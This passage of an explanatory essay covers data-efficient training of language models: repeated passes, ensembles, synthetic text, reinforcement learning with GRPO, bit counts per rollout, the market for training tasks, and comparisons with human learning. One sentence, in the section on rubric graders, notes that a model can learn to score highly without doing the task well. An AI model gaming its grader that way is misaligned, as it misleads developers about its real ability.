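| Weight decay and averaging | 3.17 (estimated limit) | 5.17 times | 3.75 times |

The last column is more reliable than the limits, which come from fitting one curve to the end points of others. Savings were similar at up to 1.6 billion tokens, and the fitted curves suggest that they would persist with more text, but Llama 3 used about 10,000 times as many tokens.

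Kim and colleagues also trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model further on mathematical text. Combining the predictions of eight copies, each trained on the same 4 billion tokens, gave an average score of 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. The team calls this a 17.5-fold data saving, but part of it comes from better settings. Smaller batches and repeated passes alone raised the score of a single model trained on the 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the model trained on all the text was trained without those changes.

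Xu and colleagues found a smaller gain on top of strong weight decay by also training the model on a copy of each passage with randomly chosen tokens hidden. The model had to predict the next token in both versions. Hiding tokens makes it harder for the model to recognize a passage by an accidental detail, so it has to rely on patterns that also occur elsewhere. With 100 million tokens of text, this lowered the loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317. With 200 to 400 million, they estimate that it helped as much as training on about 1.3 times as much text. The model's score on a test of yes-or-no questions also rose from 45% to 55%, though guessing gives 50%.

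### Text written by models

Developers can also have a model write new training text. According to *WRAP++* (2026), the Nemotron-CC dataset contains about 2 trillion synthetic tokens, and synthetic text made up 40% of the pretraining data for Microsoft's Phi-4. The simplest method is to paraphrase web pages, for example as questions and answers. *WRAP++* instead pairs pages that link to each other and generates questions that require facts from both. Pairing pages at random helped little, because the writing model invented connections between them.

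Qin and colleagues compared paraphrasing training text with repeating it. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing was clearly better for models with fewer than about 50 million parameters, and repetition was clearly better above about 190 million. They used a 1.7-billion-parameter model to write the paraphrases and did not count this as training compute. Generating a token with that model takes almost six times as much computation as training a 100-million-parameter model on one token. The larger model had also been trained on a large amount of outside text, so the method doesn't show how much a model can learn from a small collection alone.

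*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates synthetic training text without using an outside model. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, although many documents deal with the same idea, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. The method uses these connections in three steps.

1. A search program finds pairs of similar documents in the training text.
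2. A model already pretrained on that text learns to write the second document of each pair when given the first.
3. This model writes new documents based on the whole collection, and a fresh model trains on the real and synthetic text together.

The synthetic documents tend to keep the central idea of the original but present it from another angle or in another genre, rather than just paraphrasing it. To test the method, Yang and colleagues started with 50 billion distinct tokens and trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a total of 1 trillion. One comparison model repeated the same 50 billion tokens 20 times, and another had access to 20 times as much real text. The synthetic documents gave better results than repetition, and on question answering they recovered up to about 60% of the gain from the additional real text. However, 20 passes are a somewhat weak baseline, because repetition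 has lost much of its value by then.

Training text doesn't have to contain language. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, began with patterns on a grid of 12 × 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At each step, a small random network sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The language model receives the successive grids as a series of tokens and has to predict the next token. Each sequence follows a new rule, so the model has to infer the rule from the earlier grids in that sequence and can't rely on memorizing old sequences. Lee and colleagues also used a file-compression program to detect and discard patterns that were too regular.

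After 164 million of these tokens, the models trained on ordinary text. They ended with 4–6% lower perplexity than models trained only on text, and needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens in total to reach the text-only models' final perplexity. This warm-up worked better than one on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. The gains on reasoning tests were small. For example, the share of school mathematics problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. It is unclear whether the benefit lasts in much larger models. Between the smaller and larger models tested, the improvement in perplexity grew on one collection of text and shrank on another.

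### Savings that cost compute

Most of these methods buy data efficiency with calculation.

| Change | Reduction in text needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| From 100 times the optimal tokens to a compute-optimal model | 25 times | Falls 5.9 times, but each use costs 4.3 times as much |
| From a compute-optimal model to one 10 times the optimal size | 3.5 times | Rises 2.9 times |
| Four passes instead of one | 3.7 times | Rises about 8% |
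| Strong weight decay and averaging five models | 3.75 times | Rises greatly |
| Hidden tokens | About 1.3 times | Roughly doubles for each update |
| Synthetic documents from the same text | Not measured as a ratio | Extra for training the writer and generating text |
| Cellular automata first | 1.3 to 1.6 times | Falls 1.3 to 1.6 times |

The reductions don't simply multiply, because the experiments start from different baselines and several of the methods address the same problem. The first two rows also come from the Chinchilla formula, so they share the weaknesses already described.

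Warming up a model on cellular automata saves both text and compute because the warm-up is short, less than 0.2% of the tokens for the largest model. Choosing better text can also save both, as a later section describes. Averaging several models saves text but uses far more compute. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters, each making 16 passes over 200 million tokens, need about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute needed for one pass with a compute-optimal model of 10 million parameters, though the small model would end with a much higher loss.

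Averaging models also takes more computation at every later use, since all of them have to run, but distillation can remove most of the extra computation. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained one new model of the same size on that text mixed with the original 200 million tokens. The new model's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained in the normal way. It therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement while needing an eighth of the computation to run.

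## Practice tasks and attempts in training language models

A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but its most likely continuation of a hard mathematics problem may not be a correct solution. Developers therefore train it further with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. This stage needs far fewer examples than pretraining, but each one takes much more computation and provides much less feedback.

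### From attempts to an update

The model receives a task, such as a competition problem, and writes several complete attempts, or rollouts. These differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. A program scores each rollout, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code against tests. Training then makes the higher-scoring rollouts more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

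A common way to calculate this update is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero directly from a pretrained one. GRPO gives each rollout in a group an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Suppose a model produces eight rollouts for a problem, two of them correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, a third as strongly.

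| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

An attempt has a strong effect on the model when its outcome is rare, whether it succeeds or fails. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task, even though the attempts took as much computation as any others.

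GRPO uses the group's average to estimate how hard the problem is for the model. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to make such estimates, which takes more memory and computation. GRPO also limits how far one update can change the probability of a rollout and adds a small penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a correct 10,000-token solution includes a long detour, training makes the detour more likely too. This effect averages out only over many rollouts, because useless detours also appear in failed rollouts, where training makes them less likely.

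### Why the starting model matters

A model can learn from its successes only if it has some. If it solves a task once in ten attempts, the chance of at least one success in 64 is

$$1 - 0.9^{64} = 99.9\%$$

and it will have about six successes on average. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.999999⁶⁴, or 0.0064%. A developer would have to run about 16,000 groups of 64 to expect a single success. Even then, that success might be a lucky guess with faulty reasoning.

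A model therefore learns nothing from hard tasks until it can sometimes solve them. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, filters out tasks that produce no successful rollouts. This saves computation, but the model still doesn't learn to do those tasks.

Developers can instead improve the starting model. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains why many now add a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Web text contains few examples of someone working through a long task with tools, so a model trained on it rarely behaves that way. Mid-training uses text that resembles the desired behaviour. This raises the model's success rate enough for practice to begin and reduces how much practice has to change the model.

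DeepSeek-R1-Zero's starting model was already good enough to improve through reinforcement learning. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### At most one bit per attempt

Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025) that this kind of training gives a model very little information for the computation it uses. In pretraining, every token provides a correction. Picking one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a well-trained model can already predict much of the text. Ord therefore estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information during most of pretraining.

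A pass-or-fail check provides at most one bit per rollout. If a rollout is 10,000 tokens long, that is 0.0001 bits per token. For a software task that takes a person an hour or two, Ord guesses that a rollout needs about a million tokens, which leaves a millionth of a bit per token. He puts the overall drop in information per hour of training at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. (The amount of activity before each useful signal, or effective horizon, also matters for forecasts of AI progress, which a later section covers.)

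The full bit is available only if the model succeeds half the time. For a success rate *p*, the average information in a result is

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 0.47 bits at a success rate of one in ten, 0.08 at one in a hundred and 0.00002 at one in a million. It also falls towards zero as the success rate approaches 100%.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 5.3 million rollouts, in 10,400 updates of 512 each. Checking whether a rollout was correct could provide at most one bit, so the checks provided at most 5.3 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining provided about 5.5 terabytes, 8 million times as much. The correctness checks, together with a simple reward for the right format, were still enough to raise the model's AIME score fivefold.

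The main reply to Ord is that the few bits a model gets from practice are all about whether it completed the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts his count but points out that most of what a model learns from predicting text has nothing to do with completing a given task. Predicting text does produce useful corrections, but they are obscured by a much larger number of irrelevant ones. The essay reports that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten updates. With DeepSeek's settings, ten updates would contain at most 5,120 bits, about as much as a text message of 640 characters.

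As evidence, the essay cites another way to use the same rollouts, which is to keep the successful ones and train the model to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. This gives a correction at every token, so by Ord's count it should work far better than reinforcement learning, but in practice it works less well. The comparison isn't conclusive, because this method also discards the failed rollouts, which GRPO uses.

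The strength of the starting model explains much of the remaining puzzle. If a model already uses a method one time in ten, training it to use that method every time takes, in principle, only log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. Learning a language from nothing takes far more. The essay therefore agrees with Ord that practice alone could not replace pretraining.

Ord warns that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is worth far more than other information. He suspects that the shortage of bits limits breadth more than depth. A model would become very good at the tasks it practises but improve less at everything else, whereas pretraining improves thousands of skills nobody targeted. The essay also predicts this pattern. If this is right, developers need tasks for each skill they want to improve, and the number of different tasks matters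 more than the number of rollouts.

### How much practice published recipes use

Few leading companies publish these amounts, so the best evidence comes from open research. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to study how results improve with more training. Its longest run, with an 8-billion-parameter model, can be compared with R1-Zero's.

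| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Khatri and colleagues' longest run |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | About 80,000 in mathematics, code, science and logic | About 52,000 in mathematics |
| Rollouts each time a task comes up | 16 | 16 |
| Rollouts per update | 512 | 2,048 |
| Updates | 10,400 | 7,400 |
| Total rollouts | 5.3 million | 15 million |
| Average rollouts per task | 67 | About 290 |
| GPU-hours | 100,000 | 100,000, on newer chips |

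Some of these figures are uncertain. DeepSeek writes that R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times. That would imply about 208,000 questions with 26 rollouts each, but DeepSeek's list of reasoning tasks adds up to only 80,000. Khatri and colleagues call the 2,048 "prompts", but they probably mean rollouts, because they describe their larger batches as 2.5 times the usual size of 768 rollouts.

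These models attempted each problem dozens or hundreds of times, whereas a person working through a textbook tries a problem once or twice. But the number of different problems was tiny compared with the amount of text in pretraining, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining. Companies have since used much more computation for reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

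They found that the success rate follows an S-shaped curve as computation grows:

$$\frac{R - R_0}{A - R_0} = \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, *R* is the rate after computation *C*, and *A* is the ceiling the model approaches. *C*mid is the amount of computation that produces half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With *B* = 2, the model gets 20% of the possible gain at half of *C*mid, 50% at *C*mid, 80% at twice *C*mid and 94% at four times *C*mid, after which more practice on the same tasks adds little.

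The curve can predict long runs from short ones. Fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, it closely predicted the next 50,000. It also shows which changes raise the ceiling and which only help the model reach it sooner. Bigger models, longer rollouts and larger batches raised the ceiling. Scout, a mixture-of-experts model much larger than the 8-billion-parameter one, beat the smaller model's result using a sixth as much reinforcement learning computation. Varying the number of attempts per problem between 8, 16, 24 and 32 made almost no difference when the total number of rollouts stayed the same.

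These curves hold the set of tasks fixed, so they don't show how much a model would gain from more tasks. They also measure success on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. In runs with small batches, that success rate kept rising after scores on other tests had stopped improving, which fits Ord's concern about breadth.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* is more pessimistic about additional practice. Using OpenAI's published results, he estimates that reinforcement learning computation must increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computation when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on this and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Ord's estimate describes one company's early reasoning models, so it is weak evidence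 about current training methods.

Much less practice can be enough to adapt a model to a particular job. AWS AI Labs' *Customizing multiturn AI agents with reinforcement learning* describes experiments in which success rates rose significantly with relatively little training data, both for personal assistants and for agents that look up documents to answer questions. The essay's ten updates would involve at most 320 different tasks with DeepSeek's settings. Such results depend on the model already having most of the required skills, so they don't show that a few hundred tasks could teach it a new field.

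### Mechanize's estimate of working time

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) measures tasks by how long a person would need to do each one once, because tasks differ too much in length for a simple count to mean much. It estimates that if companies spent as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, they would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years in total. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil work for Mechanize, a startup that develops simulated work environments and training data, so the company benefits if laboratories believe they need many tasks.

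The calculation starts with a figure of about 600,000 mathematics problems for DeepSeek-R1's training. At five minutes each, those would take a person almost six years without a break. The calculation puts the model's reinforcement learning at 6 × 10²³ FLOP and assumes that future runs will use a thousand times as much compute, with the same number of attempts per task. A person would then need about 6,000 years to do the tasks, which is rounded to the nearest order of magnitude, 10,000 years.

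The figure of 600,000 tasks is wrong. DeepSeek's roughly 600,000 reasoning samples were finished solutions for the model to imitate after its first round of practice. The same calculation gives about 800 years with the 80,000 reasoning tasks that DeepSeek lists, and about 2,000 years with 208,000 tasks.

On the other hand, these years count all 24 hours of each day. Barnett and colleagues compare their total with the effort that went into Windows Server 2008 and the game GTA V, which people presumably built in normal working hours. At 2,000 hours a year, 800 to 2,000 continuous years become roughly 3,000 to 9,000 working years. The two errors therefore mostly cancel, and 10,000 is still a reasonable rough figure if it means working years.

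The number of tasks needed also depends on how often the model attempts each one. Khatri and colleagues' model practised each problem about four times as often as R1-Zero did. If future runs practised each task that often, they would need about a quarter as many tasks for the same computation.

Barnett and colleagues propose getting this many tasks by having models rebuild existing software from a detailed specification. The copy must behave exactly like the original program, so the original can be used to check it. This would reuse work people have already done, much as pretraining reuses text. They admit that writing thorough tests would still take considerable engineering effort and that programmers rarely have to copy software exactly.

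### Who writes the tasks and checks

Even mathematics problems need a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness was hard to determine. For competition programming, it collected 7,655 problems from two websites that don't publish their test cases, so it had a model write programs to generate tests. It kept only the tests that known correct solutions passed, then selected those that known wrong solutions failed.

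People also shaped how DeepSeek-R1, the version for users, presents its reasoning. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked the results.

Many office tasks have no single right answer. For these tasks, experts can write a marking scheme, or rubric, that another model uses to grade each rollout. For a legal report, the rubric might award a point for each risk that the report should mention. Ten such points allow 11 totals, so the score could provide up to 3.5 bits instead of one. But a model can learn to get high grades without doing the task well. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks for this reason, and used human-preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage.

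Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, describes the resulting industry in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. Companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. The experts write example solutions and marking schemes and explain their reasoning. Patel estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts, and that the industry earns billions of dollars a year.

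For tasks that involve using a computer, laboratories also need environments in which a model can act. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* lists building these "gyms", designing tasks for them and checking whether the agent succeeded among the main problems in training such agents. According to SemiAnalysis, more than 35 companies sell environments. Some sell copies of a website's interface, such as DoorDash's, for about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Five hundred would cost $10 million, a small part of what laboratories are willing to spend. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

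Expensive tasks can be worth buying because training on each one uses so much computation. Suppose each attempt costs 50 cents and the model makes 290 attempts at each task. The attempts then cost $145, so it makes little sense to use a badly designed task to save a few dollars. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* makes this argument and predicts that laboratories will come to prefer a small number of carefully made tasks to many generated ones. Mechanize makes tasks by hand, so it would benefit from that change.

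Models can now do some of this work themselves. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues had an agent write research questions and checks based on a collection of documents, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer them. During training, the model searched a stored set of web pages instead of the live web. This cut the waiting time per attempt from 186 seconds to 0.8, and search fees from $4,548 to $17.52. On the live web, the model's accuracy was 38.2% after this training, compared with 35.4% after training on live searches and 27.5% before either.

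### Getting more from each attempt

The simplest saving is to avoid attempts that the model learns nothing from. Khatri and colleagues calculated each update without the groups in which every attempt had the same result. They also permanently dropped any problem the model solved at least 90% of the time, because easy problems usually stay easy. Both changes raised the performance ceiling in their early tests.

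Reusing old rollouts, which helped so much on Atari, works poorly here, and DeepSeek trained on each rollout only once. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* suggests that a pretrained model is so finely adjusted that data from an older version of it easily pushes it in a harmful direction. Even rounding errors matter, because they make the software that writes rollouts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. When Khatri and colleagues made the last step of this calculation more precise, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61% in one comparison, although the gain was small once they had made their other improvements. Slightly old rollouts do no harm, and they got the best results by letting training run up to eight updates ahead of the model writing the rollouts.

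A rollout can also provide more information than its final score. When a program fails its tests, the error messages often show what went wrong, but standard GRPO uses only the final score of a single answer. *MURPHY* (Soatto, 2026) presents a version of GRPO for coding tasks with several rounds that uses feedback and retrospectively credits earlier attempts. A first attempt that fails but leads to a correct second one can then count as partly useful.

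A stronger model can give even more detailed feedback. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Lu (2025) has a stronger model assess each token of a smaller model's attempts, so a 10,000-token attempt produces thousands of corrections instead of one. This works only if a stronger model already exists. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, the model learns from its own earlier attempts, so it doesn't need a stronger one.

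Amazon is working on the same problem for agents, whose rollouts are especially long and expensive. *Toward sample-efficient agentic post-training* (Golatkar, 2026) gives five lessons on helping agents learn more from each training run.

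## Whether people learn from less

AI systems are trained on far more text and practice than people get, and many writers take this as a sign that the systems lack something important.

1. People master language, games and driving from little experience.
2. AI systems need vastly more experience to do the same.
3. Current methods therefore lack something basic that the brain has.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else explains the difference. For example, people might start with knowledge that the comparison leaves out, or have much larger networks.

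### Words and miles

Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He assumes a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words by age 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio of tokens to words is therefore about 100,000 for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens and a million for one trained on 200 trillion.

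Published figures support the lower end of this range. Two hundred million words are about 267 million tokens, and Llama 4 Scout was trained on 40 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. A ratio of a million would require far more training text than the developers of any open model have reported.

But this ratio, like the one between AlphaZero and a chess professional, compares learners that reach different levels. Language models can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which no 18-year-old can do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that disputes Patel's kind of argument, adds that even the language models of 2022 were better than people at predicting the next token. Developers also choose to train on more text than they need, to make their models cheaper to run. The argument should instead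 be based on how much text a model would need to use language as well as an average 18-year-old and no better.

The driving figures have similar problems. Patel puts a teenager's practice at about 20 hours. The LessWrong post says Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles autonomously on public roads, and Tesla's customers have supervised its self-driving software for 10 billion miles. Assuming an average of 30 miles an hour, the totals compare as follows.

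| | Miles | Hours | Multiple of a learner's practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner driver | 600 | 20 | 1 |
| Waymo | 200 million | 6.7 million | 330,000 |
| Tesla | 10 billion | 333 million | 17 million |

These totals show how far the cars have driven, not how much driving the software needed in order to learn. They include trips the cars made when they could already drive well, but leave out the billions of simulated miles on which Waymo also trains.

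A teenager has also spent 16 years watching how things move. Patel replies that even counting those years, she has had at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. Tesla's total is 3,600 times that, which fits his claim, but Waymo's is only about 70 times.

### What players know before they start

Researchers can measure how much people rely on earlier knowledge by hiding the clues that players use in a video game. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, began with a small game in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs. Another 40 played the same game with abstract textures in place of the pictures, and took about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. A reinforcement learning program with an extra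 reward for curiosity needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

The team then built a larger game with ladders, spikes, an enemy, and a key that opens a door. A different group of 120 people played each version.

| What the version hid or changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
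| Background textures hide which surfaces are solid | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Hidden surfaces, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, with decoys everywhere | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues together | 20 | 40 |

General assumptions mattered more than specific facts. Knowing that keys open doors saved players a few minutes, but being able to tell which parts of the screen were objects saved them more. In the hardest version, players wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the team had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average time of 20 minutes may therefore understate the difficulty.

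Hiding the clues slowed people about elevenfold, but the original gap between people and the program was more than a thousandfold, so the clues explain only part of it. At about 3,000 inputs a minute, people's 20 minutes of play comes to about 60,000 inputs. The program needed more than 60 times as many, on an easier game.

The remaining gap could come from prior knowledge, because even in the hardest version players knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left. The researchers themselves tried a version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys and found it extremely hard, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program also had a prior. Hiding what the objects were and where they were made no significant difference to it, but it needed nearly twice as many inputs when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type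 of network is designed for images in which they do.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with human-like assumptions

If prior knowledge explains how fast people learn, a program with similar knowledge should learn about as fast. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a program called EMPA. It assumes that a game consists of objects of various classes, that contact between objects of two given classes always has the same effect, and that the game ends when the number of objects in some class reaches zero. It then learns each game by repeating a cycle of modeling,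 exploration and planning.

1. It scores possible sets of rules by how well they explain what has happened so far.
2. It looks for pairs of classes that it has not yet seen touch, and makes a plan to bring them together.
3. It uses the most probable rules to simulate the results of its actions, and picks those that lead towards winning or towards an informative contact.

With ten classes of objects, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules, but about 125 well-chosen yes-or-no observations could in principle identify the right one, since log₂(3.6 × 10³⁷) ≈ 125. A program that has to learn from scratch that objects exist has to choose among far more possibilities.

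The team compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, with 20 people playing each. Every object appeared as a plain coloured block, so its appearance gave no clue to what it did. Learning efficiency was the share of levels won multiplied by the number won per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human result in 79 games. DDQN, an improved version of DQN, was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In one game, where players push boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. DDQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won the others.

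EMPA shows that a machine can learn these games about as fast as a person, but it started with two big advantages. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, so it didn't have to learn to recognise objects. The games were also written in the same language it used to describe their rules. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in settings that fit its assumptions less closely.

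EMPA's assumptions about rules were not enough on their own. When the team replaced its planned experiments with random exploration, EMPA failed in many games. Some of the human advantage may therefore lie in choosing what to try next, which is as much part of the learning method as prior knowledge. EMPA also doesn't use deep learning, so its success doesn't show that today's neural networks would do as well if they started with better prior knowledge.

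### Sight and the other senses

A child who hears 200 million words also sees the things those words describe. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in more than 50 times as much data through the eyes as a language model's training text contains. The LessWrong post corrects his figures and extends them to age 12:

$$10^6 \text{ fibres} \times 10 \text{ bits/s} \times 1.2 \times (2 \times 10^8 \text{ s}) = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

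The factor of 1.2 accounts for the second eye, which sees mostly the same things as the first, and brings the total to 300 terabytes. At 4 bits of information per token, 40 trillion tokens of text contain 20 terabytes, so the child has received about 15 times as much information as the model.

That number is an upper limit on what a child could learn from. The rate per fibre comes from experiments on guinea pigs, and much of what the eyes send is repetitive. An hour in a familiar room provides about 5 gigabytes at this rate, but very little new information. Patel estimates that a person receives only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data by adulthood, less than the training text of a leading model.

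Blind people provide a more direct test. Byrnes, commenting on the post, points out that people who are blind from birth, and even deafblind people, are basically as intelligent as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. He recalls, without having rechecked, that sight supplies more than 99% of the brain's sensory data. If so, a blind child would receive less than 3 terabytes by age 12, about a seventh of the information in the model's text. But the post suggests that the other senses together might add as much data as sight does, in which case a blind child would still receive more than the model.

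The two estimates for the other senses differ about a hundredfold, so the total for a blind child is very uncertain. Still, most of the 300 terabytes can't be essential to general intelligence if blind people do without them. Some contact with the physical world may still be essential, since deafblind people learn a great deal by touch and movement. Byrnes also notes that a fair comparison with sighted people should include the images that leading models train on.

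Patel makes a similar argument about deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading. He says they take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent. This is less convincing because he doesn't count signed conversation, which is also language.

### What a genome can hold

Another explanation is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining over hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to store the results. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, but each of its 3 billion letters has only four possible values, so it holds at most 0.75 gigabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, about 13,000 times as much. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, so a newborn can't inherit anything like a trained language model.

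Useful prior knowledge can be very compact, however. EMPA's assumptions about objects and contact take up little space compared with a genome, and it learned hundreds or thousands of times faster with them than DDQN did in many games. Evolution could have supplied such assumptions without storing any facts about the world. Dubey and colleagues cite studies in which infants as young as two months expected objects to move as connected wholes. Infants begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognize particular objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. Losing the assumptions that appear earliest also hurt players most.

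The genome could also specify what a person finds rewarding. Adam Marblestone, whom Patel interviewed, has argued that these built-in goals were the more important product of evolution. Curiosity is the clearest example. The LessWrong post cites Agent57, a program that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It scored above the human benchmark in all 57 standard Atari games, including some where reward is so rare that earlier programs had found almost none.

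Finally, the brain might have a better rule for adjusting its connections. The post gives one reason to doubt this, which is that the biologically plausible rules researchers have proposed do no better on computer chips than the standard method. But nobody knows which rule the brain uses, so these results are weak evidence about it.

Evolution therefore probably explains some of the gap, at least in games. It seems less able to explain the gap in language, because no genome contains English vocabulary. Patel adds that evolution can't explain why an AI model still needs so much data for each additional skill after pretraining.

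### Synapses and parameters

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is very large, with roughly 100 trillion to 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, while the LessWrong post uses a rumoured 10 trillion for Claude Mythos. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 15 to 20 times as large as these models.

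That exchange rate is a guess. A study that the post cites found that imitating one neuron from the cortex took an artificial network of five to eight layers, which suggests that a synapse may do more than a parameter. Byrnes has argued that much of this complexity serves no purpose in computation. Similarly, engineers describe the physics of a transistor with 22 parameters, although in a computer it only switches on and off.

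Even a correct exchange rate wouldn't settle the question, because the scaling formula for language models limits how much a larger model can reduce the text it needs. Enlarging a compute-optimal model without limit cuts the text needed by a factor of only 7 or 8. Starting from a heavily overtrained model, the factor is nearly 180, which would still leave about 800 of the original ratio of 150,000. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve, which is a reasonable reading if the formula holds for such extreme models.

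The post gives network size more weight when it discusses driving. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. By the same crude count, the brain is more than 4,000 times as large. A company whose software has to fit in a car can compensate for the small network only with more data, so its mileage is weak evidence of how much data a larger network would need.

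### New games after long preparation

Many of these comparisons are between a person with years of prior learning and a network that starts from random parameters. EfficientZero learned from scratch to match the human average on Atari in two hours of play, but the human tester had already learned to see and to use a joystick when his two hours began.

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of abstract puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, and it solved 44% of the public test set. The best language models, after far more training, now reach 98.5% on this benchmark, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

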